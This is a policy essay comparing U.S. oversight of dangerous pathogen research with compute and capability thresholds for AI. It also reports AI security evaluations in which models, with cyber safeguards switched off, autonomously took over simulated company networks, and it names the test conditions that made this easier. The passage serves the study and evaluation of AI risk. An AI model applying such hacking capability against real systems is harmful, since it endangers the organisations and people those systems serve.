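An experiment's tier depends heavily on a list that puts organisms into four risk groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines Group 1 organisms as those that don't cause disease in healthy adults, and Group 4 organisms as those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Doctors have seen what most of these organisms do to people, so the list records experience rather than forecasts.

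The Guidelines also set a limit on quantity. Most work with the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* is exempt, but a researcher who wants to grow more than 10 litres of it at once needs the committee's approval. The bacteria are no more dangerous in larger volumes, though a bigger tank can cause a bigger spill. Volume is a proxy for risk, as training compute is, and the exact threshold is just as arbitrary. This does little harm here because crossing the threshold leads to review by a local committee rather than a ban.

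One weakness of the Guidelines is that they apply to a technique, the use of recombinant DNA. A researcher who grows a dangerous natural virus without altering its genes may fall outside them, while someone who moves a harmless gene between harmless bacteria must at least look up the exemption. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research. Basing the rules on recombinant DNA made sense when the technique was new and nobody knew what it might produce. Rules that define which AI research they cover by naming today's training techniques would probably become outdated in the same way.

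### The select agent list

A second list covers what laboratories possess. Under two laws passed in 2002, the health and agriculture departments keep lists of "select agents", the organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Laboratories that hold them must register, along with the staff who have access. According to the Congressional Research Service, 226 entities and 8,599 individuals were registered in 2023, and the departments must review the lists at least every two years.

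This scope rule is very clear, because a laboratory knows whether it has anthrax. For toxins, the regulations do not cover an investigator who never holds more than a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. The limits differ because botulinum toxin is far more poisonous, which toxicologists can measure.

Compute thresholds resemble quantity limits on toxins. But a regulator can use a toxin's lethal dose to estimate roughly how many people a gram could kill, and nobody has an equivalent measure for 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

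The list's weakness is that it covers little of what a registered laboratory does with an agent. Highly pathogenic avian influenza was already a select agent in 2011, when two research teams caused the dispute that led to the next set of rules.

### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The two NIH-funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Scientists often use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. At the time, H5N1 killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped work while the argument went on.

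Critics worried that the altered virus might escape and that someone might copy the work from the published papers. The government responded with two policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The first, in 2012, was for federal agencies, and the second, in 2014, was for research institutions. The two policies covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies.

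A project had to match both lists. The 15 agents included anthrax, plague, Ebola and bird flu, and the seven types of experiment included making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, which gives 105 possible combinations. If a project matched one of them, a reviewer had to judge whether the results could reasonably be expected to lend themselves to misuse. So the DURC policies did contain an outcome test, but most biologists never reached it because they didn't work with any of the 15 agents.

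The fixed list saved time but left out some risky research. It covered work to make plague resistant to antibiotics but not work to make a bat coronavirus better at infecting people, because none of the 15 agents was a coronavirus. Institutions could choose to review such work themselves, but ASPR notes that this wouldn't bring it under federal oversight.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

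In October 2014, after several unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for selected "gain-of-function" research. Broadly, the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which includes much harmless biology. The pause applied only to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it believed were affected, according to the Congressional Research Service.

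The best-known borderline case in the field is a grant that NIH decided the pause did not affect. It funded a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit. The researchers took a bat virus called WIV1 and gave it spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight other coronaviruses. The altered viruses could infect human cells. Some critics argue that the pause should have applied. Others reply that the original WIV1 could also infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced anything.

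Both sides broadly agree on what the researchers did. They disagree about which baseline to compare the result with and how large a change counts, and forecasting the result wouldn't have settled either question. An outcome test therefore needs a stated baseline as well as a stated outcome.

A framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" replaced the pause in 2017. It had no list of agents. It covered any pathogen that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was likely to be highly virulent, and resulted from work that increased its transmissibility or virulence. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would review any project that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use such a pathogen before NIH could fund it.

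HHS was the only department that set up a review under the framework, and the Congressional Research Service says few projects were reported. HHS didn't publish how many projects, if any, researchers withdrew after funders referred them, and the web page that once listed approved projects is no longer active. The low count could mean that such research is rare or that funders read the definition narrowly, and outsiders can't tell which without information on the withdrawn and rejected projects.

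The definition's more obvious fault was that it required high virulence as well as high transmissibility. Covid killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than H5N1 did. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 1.1% for Covid in the United States. A laboratory that created a similar virus could have argued that it wasn't virulent enough to qualify. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a federal advisory board proposed in 2022 to extend review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates, with Covid as the example. So an outcome test can also go out of date if the people who write it consider only past disasters.

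### Two categories in 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier policies into one with two categories.

Category 1 kept the list of agents and enlarged it to include all select agents, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most Risk Group 3 pathogens. Whether research on these agents was in scope also depended on nine experimental outcomes and a judgement about misuse. If an organism was too new to have a risk group, the institution had to work out what level of containment it needed, and Category 1 covered it if it needed one of the two highest levels. This default addresses the main complaint about lists, which is that they never include new dangers.

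The policy also deliberately excludes some Risk Group 3 pathogens, including HIV, the fungi that cause valley fever, and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. When a rule uses a list, drafters can make such exceptions in a footnote.

Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework and had no list. It covered pathogens that could spread uncontrollably in people and cause "moderate to severe" disease, which would include something like Covid. Research fell under it only if the researcher expected one of four results, such as greater transmissibility in humans or the return of an extinct pathogen, and the end product was a possible threat to public health, health systems or national security. The federal department above the funding agency also had to review this research.

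Both categories depended on what could be "reasonably anticipated". The policy defined this as a result that relevant experts would generally expect with "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need to be confident that the result would occur, but a highly unlikely result didn't count, even if it was technically possible.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long pressed for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). His praise for the policy's precision is useful evidence because he wanted more oversight.

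### The 2025 order and tuberculosis

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and directing officials to revise or replace the policy. Some researchers welcomed the order, and Lipsitch cautiously supported it, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts found its wording vague and so broad that it might stop valuable, low-risk studies.

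NIH then had to decide which of its existing grants met the new definition, and it suspended about 40 projects, some of them on tuberculosis. Microbiologists commonly expose bacteria to an antibiotic and study the resistant survivors to learn how the drug works or how quickly it will stop working. The 2024 list would have excluded this work by name, but a test based on outcomes alone covers it because resistance to treatment is one of the outcomes.

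The 2024 list left out routine tuberculosis experiments, but it would also have left out work on a laboratory strain that resisted every useful drug, which would be a serious hazard. Someone who knows the field can tell the two cases apart fairly easily, but neither a list of organisms nor a list of outcomes is enough to separate them without such a person.

### The definition in the 2026 policy

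The replacement came more than fourteen months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) makes the same contrast with the earlier reliance on a limited list of pathogens. The contrast is slightly inaccurate for the 2017 framework and Category 2, which had no list either, but it is true of DURC, which covered far more kinds of harm.

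The new policy applies to work with any "biological agent" and gives seven outcomes:

- making the agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules
- disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
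- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

These are almost the same as the seven categories in the old DURC policies. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them back to the 2004 Fink report. The government removed the other half of the old test, the list of 15 agents.

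Without the agent list, the outcomes cover a great deal of research. A biological agent is any microorganism that can cause death, disease or other harm in a living thing. Read literally, that includes viruses that kill bacteria. Researchers who hope to use those viruses as medicine often change which bacteria the viruses infect, which is the fifth outcome. Such work stays out of scope only because of a second condition, that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy gives examples such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm product, and the harm can come from information alone. This condition now excludes much of the research that the agent list used to exclude, but applying it requires a judgement each time.

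### Prohibited and potential research

The policy then bars federal funding for DGOF research, which "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. "Potential" DGOF research, which "could potentially result" in one, can go ahead if a review body finds that it isn't the prohibited kind.

A project falls under the prohibition if it meets any one of three criteria. "Seeks" is about the researchers' purpose, "achieves" is about the result, and "has a substantial risk of achieving" is a forecast. A project meant to make a virus more transmissible is therefore prohibited even if it is unlikely to succeed, and a project with harmless aims is also prohibited if the risk of that result is substantial. Under a test of purpose alone, people can avoid the prohibition by describing their aims differently, but here a good aim doesn't exempt a project. A footnote softens this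 slightly, because reviewers should weigh the benefit of research that contributes to vaccines or treatments.

The forecast is harder to apply. The policy defines "has the potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, which is almost the same wording that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". The policy doesn't define "substantial risk". A reviewer therefore has to place each project in one of three bands: highly unlikely, non-trivial or substantial.

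Suppose a team plans to grow an animal virus in human cells to test a vaccine, and the virus might adapt to the cells even though the team doesn't want it to. Three experts put the chance at 2%, 10% and 30%. All three might call the risk "non-trivial", which would mean the project needs review. The expert who said 30% would probably also call it "substantial", which would mean a ban. Two reviewers who agreed on 10% could still disagree about whether that was substantial. This disagreement would have mattered much less in 2024, when non-trivial and substantial risks both led only to review.

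The policy's wording is also somewhat confusing. Its main table allows potential DGOF research after review. A project needs a risk mitigation plan before that review, but the policy's definition of the plan rules out using it to allow DGOF "or potential DGOF research". This probably means that researchers must redesign the experiment until no prohibited outcome is expected.

The experiments below show the effect of moving from fixed lists to outcome tests. Their classifications are only probable, because reviewers would want more detail.

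| Experiment | DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make H5N1 spread between ferrets | In scope | Category 2 | Prohibited |
| Select drug-resistant tuberculosis to study an antibiotic | Out of scope | Left out by name | Review or prohibition, depending on the consequences |
| Add new spike proteins to a bat coronavirus | Out of scope | Category 2 if experts expect a pandemic threat | Review or prohibition, depending on the likelihood |
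| Design a more transmissible virus on a computer and never make it | Out of scope | Voluntary precautions | Not prohibited |

Every applicable rule brings the ferret experiment under oversight, which is unsurprising because the rules were written with it in mind. The designs differ in the middle two rows, where the 2026 policy has the widest scope and the least certain answer.

### From the researcher's attestation to the review body

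The process starts with the principal investigator, who knows the experiment best. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

If the answer is "maybe", the investigator works with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise, to write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the investigator and the committee then prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan. The agency sends these to a single independent review body for the whole government. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and the agency makes the decision.

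If the investigator answers "no", the project skips nearly all of this. The funding agency still checks the attestations for proposals it may fund, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

Suppose researchers file 1,000 negative attestations and 10 of them are wrong. An audit of a quarter of the attestations would include, on average, two or three of the wrong ones. A researcher who filed a wrong attestation every year for four years would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68). But the policy caps audits at 25% and sets no minimum, so the actual chance could be far lower.

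The penalties make up for some of this. A false attestation, or a failure to notice and report that a project has turned into DGOF research, can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. An investigator who realises that ongoing work may meet the DGOF definition must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. A cautious researcher would rather lose some months by wrongly deciding that a project meets the definition than risk their career by wrongly deciding that it doesn't. That should reduce under-inclusion, but it will also push a good deal of harmless work into review or persuade people to study something else.

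None of this can work until the review body exists and the agencies have issued guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 90 days for the review body, until 18 October, and 120 days for the guidance, until 17 November. But its introduction allows 180 days for the guidance, until 16 January 2027. By early December 2026, neither had been publicly announced. The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until both are in place. So far the outcome test has operated mainly as a freeze, because projects can't be released until someone is in place to judge them, whereas officials can apply a list on the day it comes out.

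### Research that stays on a computer

The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit research done purely on a computer (*in silico*), even if the researchers develop software or use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of the computer work and would meet either DGOF definition.

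Review thus starts when researchers turn a design into a living thing. There is a good case for this, since a file can't leak out of a laboratory and infect anyone. Much useful biology also now involves software that suggests changes to proteins or genomes, so reviewing all such work would bring a large part of the field under oversight.

Accidents are only one of the two dangers. Since the H5N1 papers, critics have also worried that other people might misuse published results, and the policy's definition of harmful consequences includes information hazards. Someone could publish the design of a more transmissible virus, and a person unknown to federal funders could then make it. The advisory board considered this risk in 2022, and Zimmer and Mueller reported that it discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The 2024 policy offered voluntary guidance on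 such work, and the 2026 policy sets up an interagency group to monitor biology and AI. That leaves AI models trained on biological data largely outside the policy.

### Complaints of vagueness and the case for judgement

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected within days of the policy's release. It supports strong oversight but calls the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and points out that broad definitions come with heavy penalties (ASM, 2026). ASM's Allen Segal told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes Brenna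 Doran, an infection-control consultant, asking what gap another committee would fill.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on DGOF research. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, defends the feature that ASM dislikes, arguing that no set of lists can cover everything biology will produce, so somebody has to think about the unclear cases. Wain-Hobson thinks investigators should start because they understand their experiments better than any official does.

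Wain-Hobson is right that a fixed list will miss new dangers, as the DURC list missed coronaviruses. Carrie Wolinetz similarly told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that oversight should be flexible (Wolinetz, 2024). ASM's complaint is mainly about a different issue, the boundary between review and prohibition. It has merit too, because a flexible rule is easier to accept when it triggers review than when it prohibits work.

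Agencies can make an outcome test more definite without bringing back the old list. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that they adopt objective criteria for DGOF research that either experts or AI reviewers could use. For example, a criterion might set how far the infectious dose has to fall before a change counts as an enhancement. Agencies could also publish worked examples, as they did for the 2024 policy.

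A list can also serve as a first filter. *Risky Business*, a guide for research funders from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, begins with a screening step that takes minutes. The funder checks whether a proposal involves certain kinds of modification or pathogens known to cause epidemics, and looks more closely only at the proposals that do. As with a compute filter, risky proposals that the screen misses get no further review. The 2024 default for unfamiliar organisms is one of the better remedies available.

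### Naming a pathogen and naming a capability

Someone drafting AI rules can borrow the list of outcomes fairly directly, because the seven outcomes correspond roughly to the abilities named in companies' capability thresholds. The list of agents has no good counterpart in AI. Plague is the same organism in every laboratory, and people knew what it did long before anyone proposed an experiment on it. A new model has no such history, so even if its developer names it before training, nobody can tell from the name what it will be able to do.

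This also makes the forecast harder. An expert who judges whether a change will make a virus more transmissible starts from a known virus and usually from similar experiments, which give the expert a basis for deciding whether the likelihood is "non-trivial." A large pre-training run has no comparable starting point, and a forecast of the model's general score doesn't provide one.

An outcome test like the American one suits fine-tuning and other modifications of an existing model better than it suits training a new model from scratch, because testers can measure the original model first. That measurement provides a baseline, which was missing from the argument over WIV1. If a model already falls just short of a biological threshold and a company plans to fine-tune it on virology data, a reviewer can say with some confidence that the experiment might push it over.

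The exclusion for computational research doesn't work for AI at all. In biology, someone has to physically make a pathogen after designing it, so a reviewer can wait for that step. A dangerous AI model is itself a file, and anyone who obtains a copy has the whole model.

The attestation process is more promising, because it doesn't depend on biology. An AI rule could require developers to state in a signed answer whether they are in scope before each project of a certain kind, instead of deciding privately, with random audits of the "no" answers. The university lab with its new training method would have to state whether it expected the method to make some listed ability much cheaper to produce. That would take an afternoon, and unlike a compute threshold, it would at least make the lab consider the question. An honest answer might well be that nobody knows. The 2026 policy doesn't allow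 for that answer, since its definition assumes that people with relevant expertise will generally agree on what to expect.

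## How well compute and testing identify dangerous models in time

Supporters of compute thresholds and supporters of capability thresholds mostly want to catch the same models. They disagree largely about two factual questions: how often compute thresholds flag the wrong models, and how often test results come too late. Data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how serious each problem is.

### Compute and ability since 2023

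Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP by Anthropic's account, which is less than twice as much.

Models' abilities changed far more than that. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. These figures suggest that a regulator who saw only the size of training runs would have underestimated the change. They don't prove that Mythos Preview's hacking ability required little compute, because the model may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

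If improvements in training methods are still equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023. But nine months is an average for language models in general. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly, so a regulator worried about that ability needs a figure specific to it.

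AISI has measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to catch up with the best closed models at hacking. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the lag has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7. The lag doesn't measure how much compute the later models used, but it limits how long a regulator can rely on having caught the first model with a new ability, because open-weight models are much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

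Compute is still relevant because, if two teams use the same data and methods, the one with more compute should get the better model. But a legal threshold applies across companies and years, and data and methods also vary.

### Ability that the training total leaves out

Better methods and distillation from larger models partly explain why some models are more capable than expected from their training compute. The compute a model uses when it runs also contributes, and is the least familiar cause.

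*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that models increasingly gain ability after training. A model can attempt a problem many times or reason longer before it answers, and developers can connect it to tools and a lasting memory. The paper reviews other people's work and has no measurements of its own on this, but AISI's tests support the argument. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed.

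A hacking attempt can use far less compute than training the model did. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, needs about two operations per parameter for each token when it runs. An attempt of 73 million tokens would therefore take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (7.3 × 10^7), or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than two millionths of the training compute, and about 3% of what the university lab uses to train its small model. Adding it to the training total would bring almost no new models into scope, although the attempt might succeed only because the user allowed that many tokens.

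A developer can build a highly capable model while staying below a compute limit, whether or not it is trying to avoid the rule. Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first filter. Ansari would also add oversight of how companies run their models.

### Hooker's critique two years later

Sara Hooker made several of these points in 2024 as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises them for policymakers.

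Hooker mainly argued that data quality, training methods and model design also determine what a model can do. That claim has held up well, and Anthropic's disclosure is probably the clearest confirmation so far.

Some of the evidence in the summary was weaker. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text. By the usual formula, the smaller model would have needed as much compute as the larger one if it had trained on 22.5 times as much text. Another example is that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, and a year later other researchers did it with two such cores and four graphics chips. That mainly shows that graphics chips do the arithmetic faster. A compute threshold counts operations, so faster chips don't affect what it measures.

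Cohere also wrote that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds then in law, so regulators might overlook present risks. This was already wrong in July 2024 for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because Kumar and Manning count four models above it by the end of 2023. It was probably right for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since the largest model they list for 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used 3.8 × 10^25.

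The summary's other main argument is that risk depends on things compute doesn't measure, such as the training data, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. This is true, but it is almost as strong an objection to capability thresholds, because a model that can write an attack on a power station has that ability whether its safeguards are on or off.

Cohere suggested that policymakers consider thresholds that change as the field advances. Kumar and Manning have since estimated the effects of both these and fixed thresholds.

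### How many models a compute threshold will catch

Their forecast, from April 2025, covers models released up to the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their median case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions to get the ranges below.

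| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When they wrote, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. According to a news report that April, tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, which fits a forecast of about 32 new ones during the year. The same forecast also predicted about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, but Anthropic, an obvious candidate to train several of them, kept most of its models below that level.

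Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This support is weaker than it seems because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their medians are also probably too low, since the Epoch AI database they used leaves out less notable models. The forecast also doesn't cover models that companies keep for internal use.

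The number of regulated models could differ from all of these figures. For instance, the EU doesn't regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can add one to the count.

A relative threshold would cover a much steadier number of models each year. If a rule applied to every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, it would include a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that, whereas under a fixed threshold its workload would keep growing.

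The count stays steady largely because of how the forecast was built, though. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, about the middle of the range assumed for 2025 onwards, and models within a factor of ten of it together use 90% of the total. If those models average 40% of the largest run's size, each takes 6.4% of the total, so there is room for about 14 of them. Total compute cancels out, so the count is the same however fast compute grows. If the industry became more concentrated and the largest run took half of all training compute, there would be room for only four or five models.

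A relative threshold can also leave out efficient models. The median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Once one does, the cut-off will be at least 10^26 FLOP, and the rule will no longer cover new models that advance the frontier with less compute than that, as some Claude models did.

### Why a smooth trend can hide a sudden ability

Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's loss, or prediction error, fairly well, but not when a given ability will appear.

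A model can get much better at a dangerous skill with almost no change in its overall loss, because that loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns software flaws, and a new model's loss on those tokens is half the old model's. If the old model's loss on them equaled its overall average, the overall loss falls by 0.005%, which is too little to notice on a graph.

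Many dangerous tasks also need a long series of successes. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps. A model with a 90% chance of getting each step right, and no retries, would finish about 3% of its attempts. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 99% it would finish 72%. So a gradual rise of nine percentage points in the success rate on each step would take the model from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it.

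Real attacks leave more room for error, because an attacker can often retry, and some steps are much harder than others. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Counting completed steps is useful to a regulator because it can show a model getting closer to success before it finishes, which a pass-or-fail result can't.

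Forecasts based on earlier tests have not been very accurate either. AISI estimates how long a hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

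### Three OpenAI models on one network

AISI's hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and chose not to plant a way in. A model starts without a login, on a machine that can reach the network, and must gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

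AISI, which built the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

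Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. Unlike most companies' networks, it was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

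The most awkward problem was an error in the network's router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. AISI's researchers describe this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", and they plan to test future models from both outside and inside the network. The error makes it harder to tell whether Astra could attack a company from the internet, but it matters less for comparing models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, as seems likely, the error can't explain why only the newer models succeeded.

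AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring ability but means the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. In other ways the result is a minimum, because AISI expects that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

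The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks much more gradual on tests with many separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports these success rates on one such set, FrontierCyber:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

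GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the relevant skill, and a regulator could have set an alarm level at its scores. But nobody could have predicted from its 17% success rate on hard challenges that the next model would solve Zero Energy every time. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may be a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for a model.

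OpenAI warned in August, based on preliminary tests, that Astra might reach the Critical level. The warning came early enough to strengthen safeguards before customers had access, but the tests could only be run once a model existed. AISI published its result in December.

A compute threshold might have brought Astra into scope before its training began, if the planned run was large enough. It would probably have brought GPT-5.6 Sol into scope as well, but it would not have shown that only one of the two could break into the network.

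### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR uses a broader measure called the time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives a model many tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

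Such rapid progress soon leaves tests with too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models. If a model solves nearly every task, its time horizon could be slightly longer than the hardest tasks or many times longer. METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, regulators couldn't have determined from that range whether the law covered the model.

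Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more when a model fails few of the tasks. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those for older models.

Time horizons seem reliable enough to track the pace of progress, but too uncertain to decide whether a particular model is in scope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, a single model's time horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a figure of 27 hours could really be about 12 or 62.

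Longer tasks would help, but they cost a lot to prepare. A tester who timed two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and would have to finish before models learned to solve most of the tasks.

Computers cannot automatically score tests of some abilities. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar limit in its data. The three measures on which it detected faster progress mostly concern programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because they can check answers automatically.

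The gap matters for thresholds on automated research, because much of a researcher's work can't be checked in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do in practice. Models succeed half the time on METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, but slightly less than half the time on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours.

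Naam's criticism is persuasive for automated research, where a company needs models to handle whatever work comes up. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a criminal can choose the jobs a model does well, run it many times and ignore the failures, and usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. A test with checkable answers is therefore fairly close to the real task of hacking.

Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too soon. When AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, it allowed each model 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. With a limit of 2.5 million, most of its successful runs would have ended early and counted as failures.

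### The two signals compared

| | Training compute | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|
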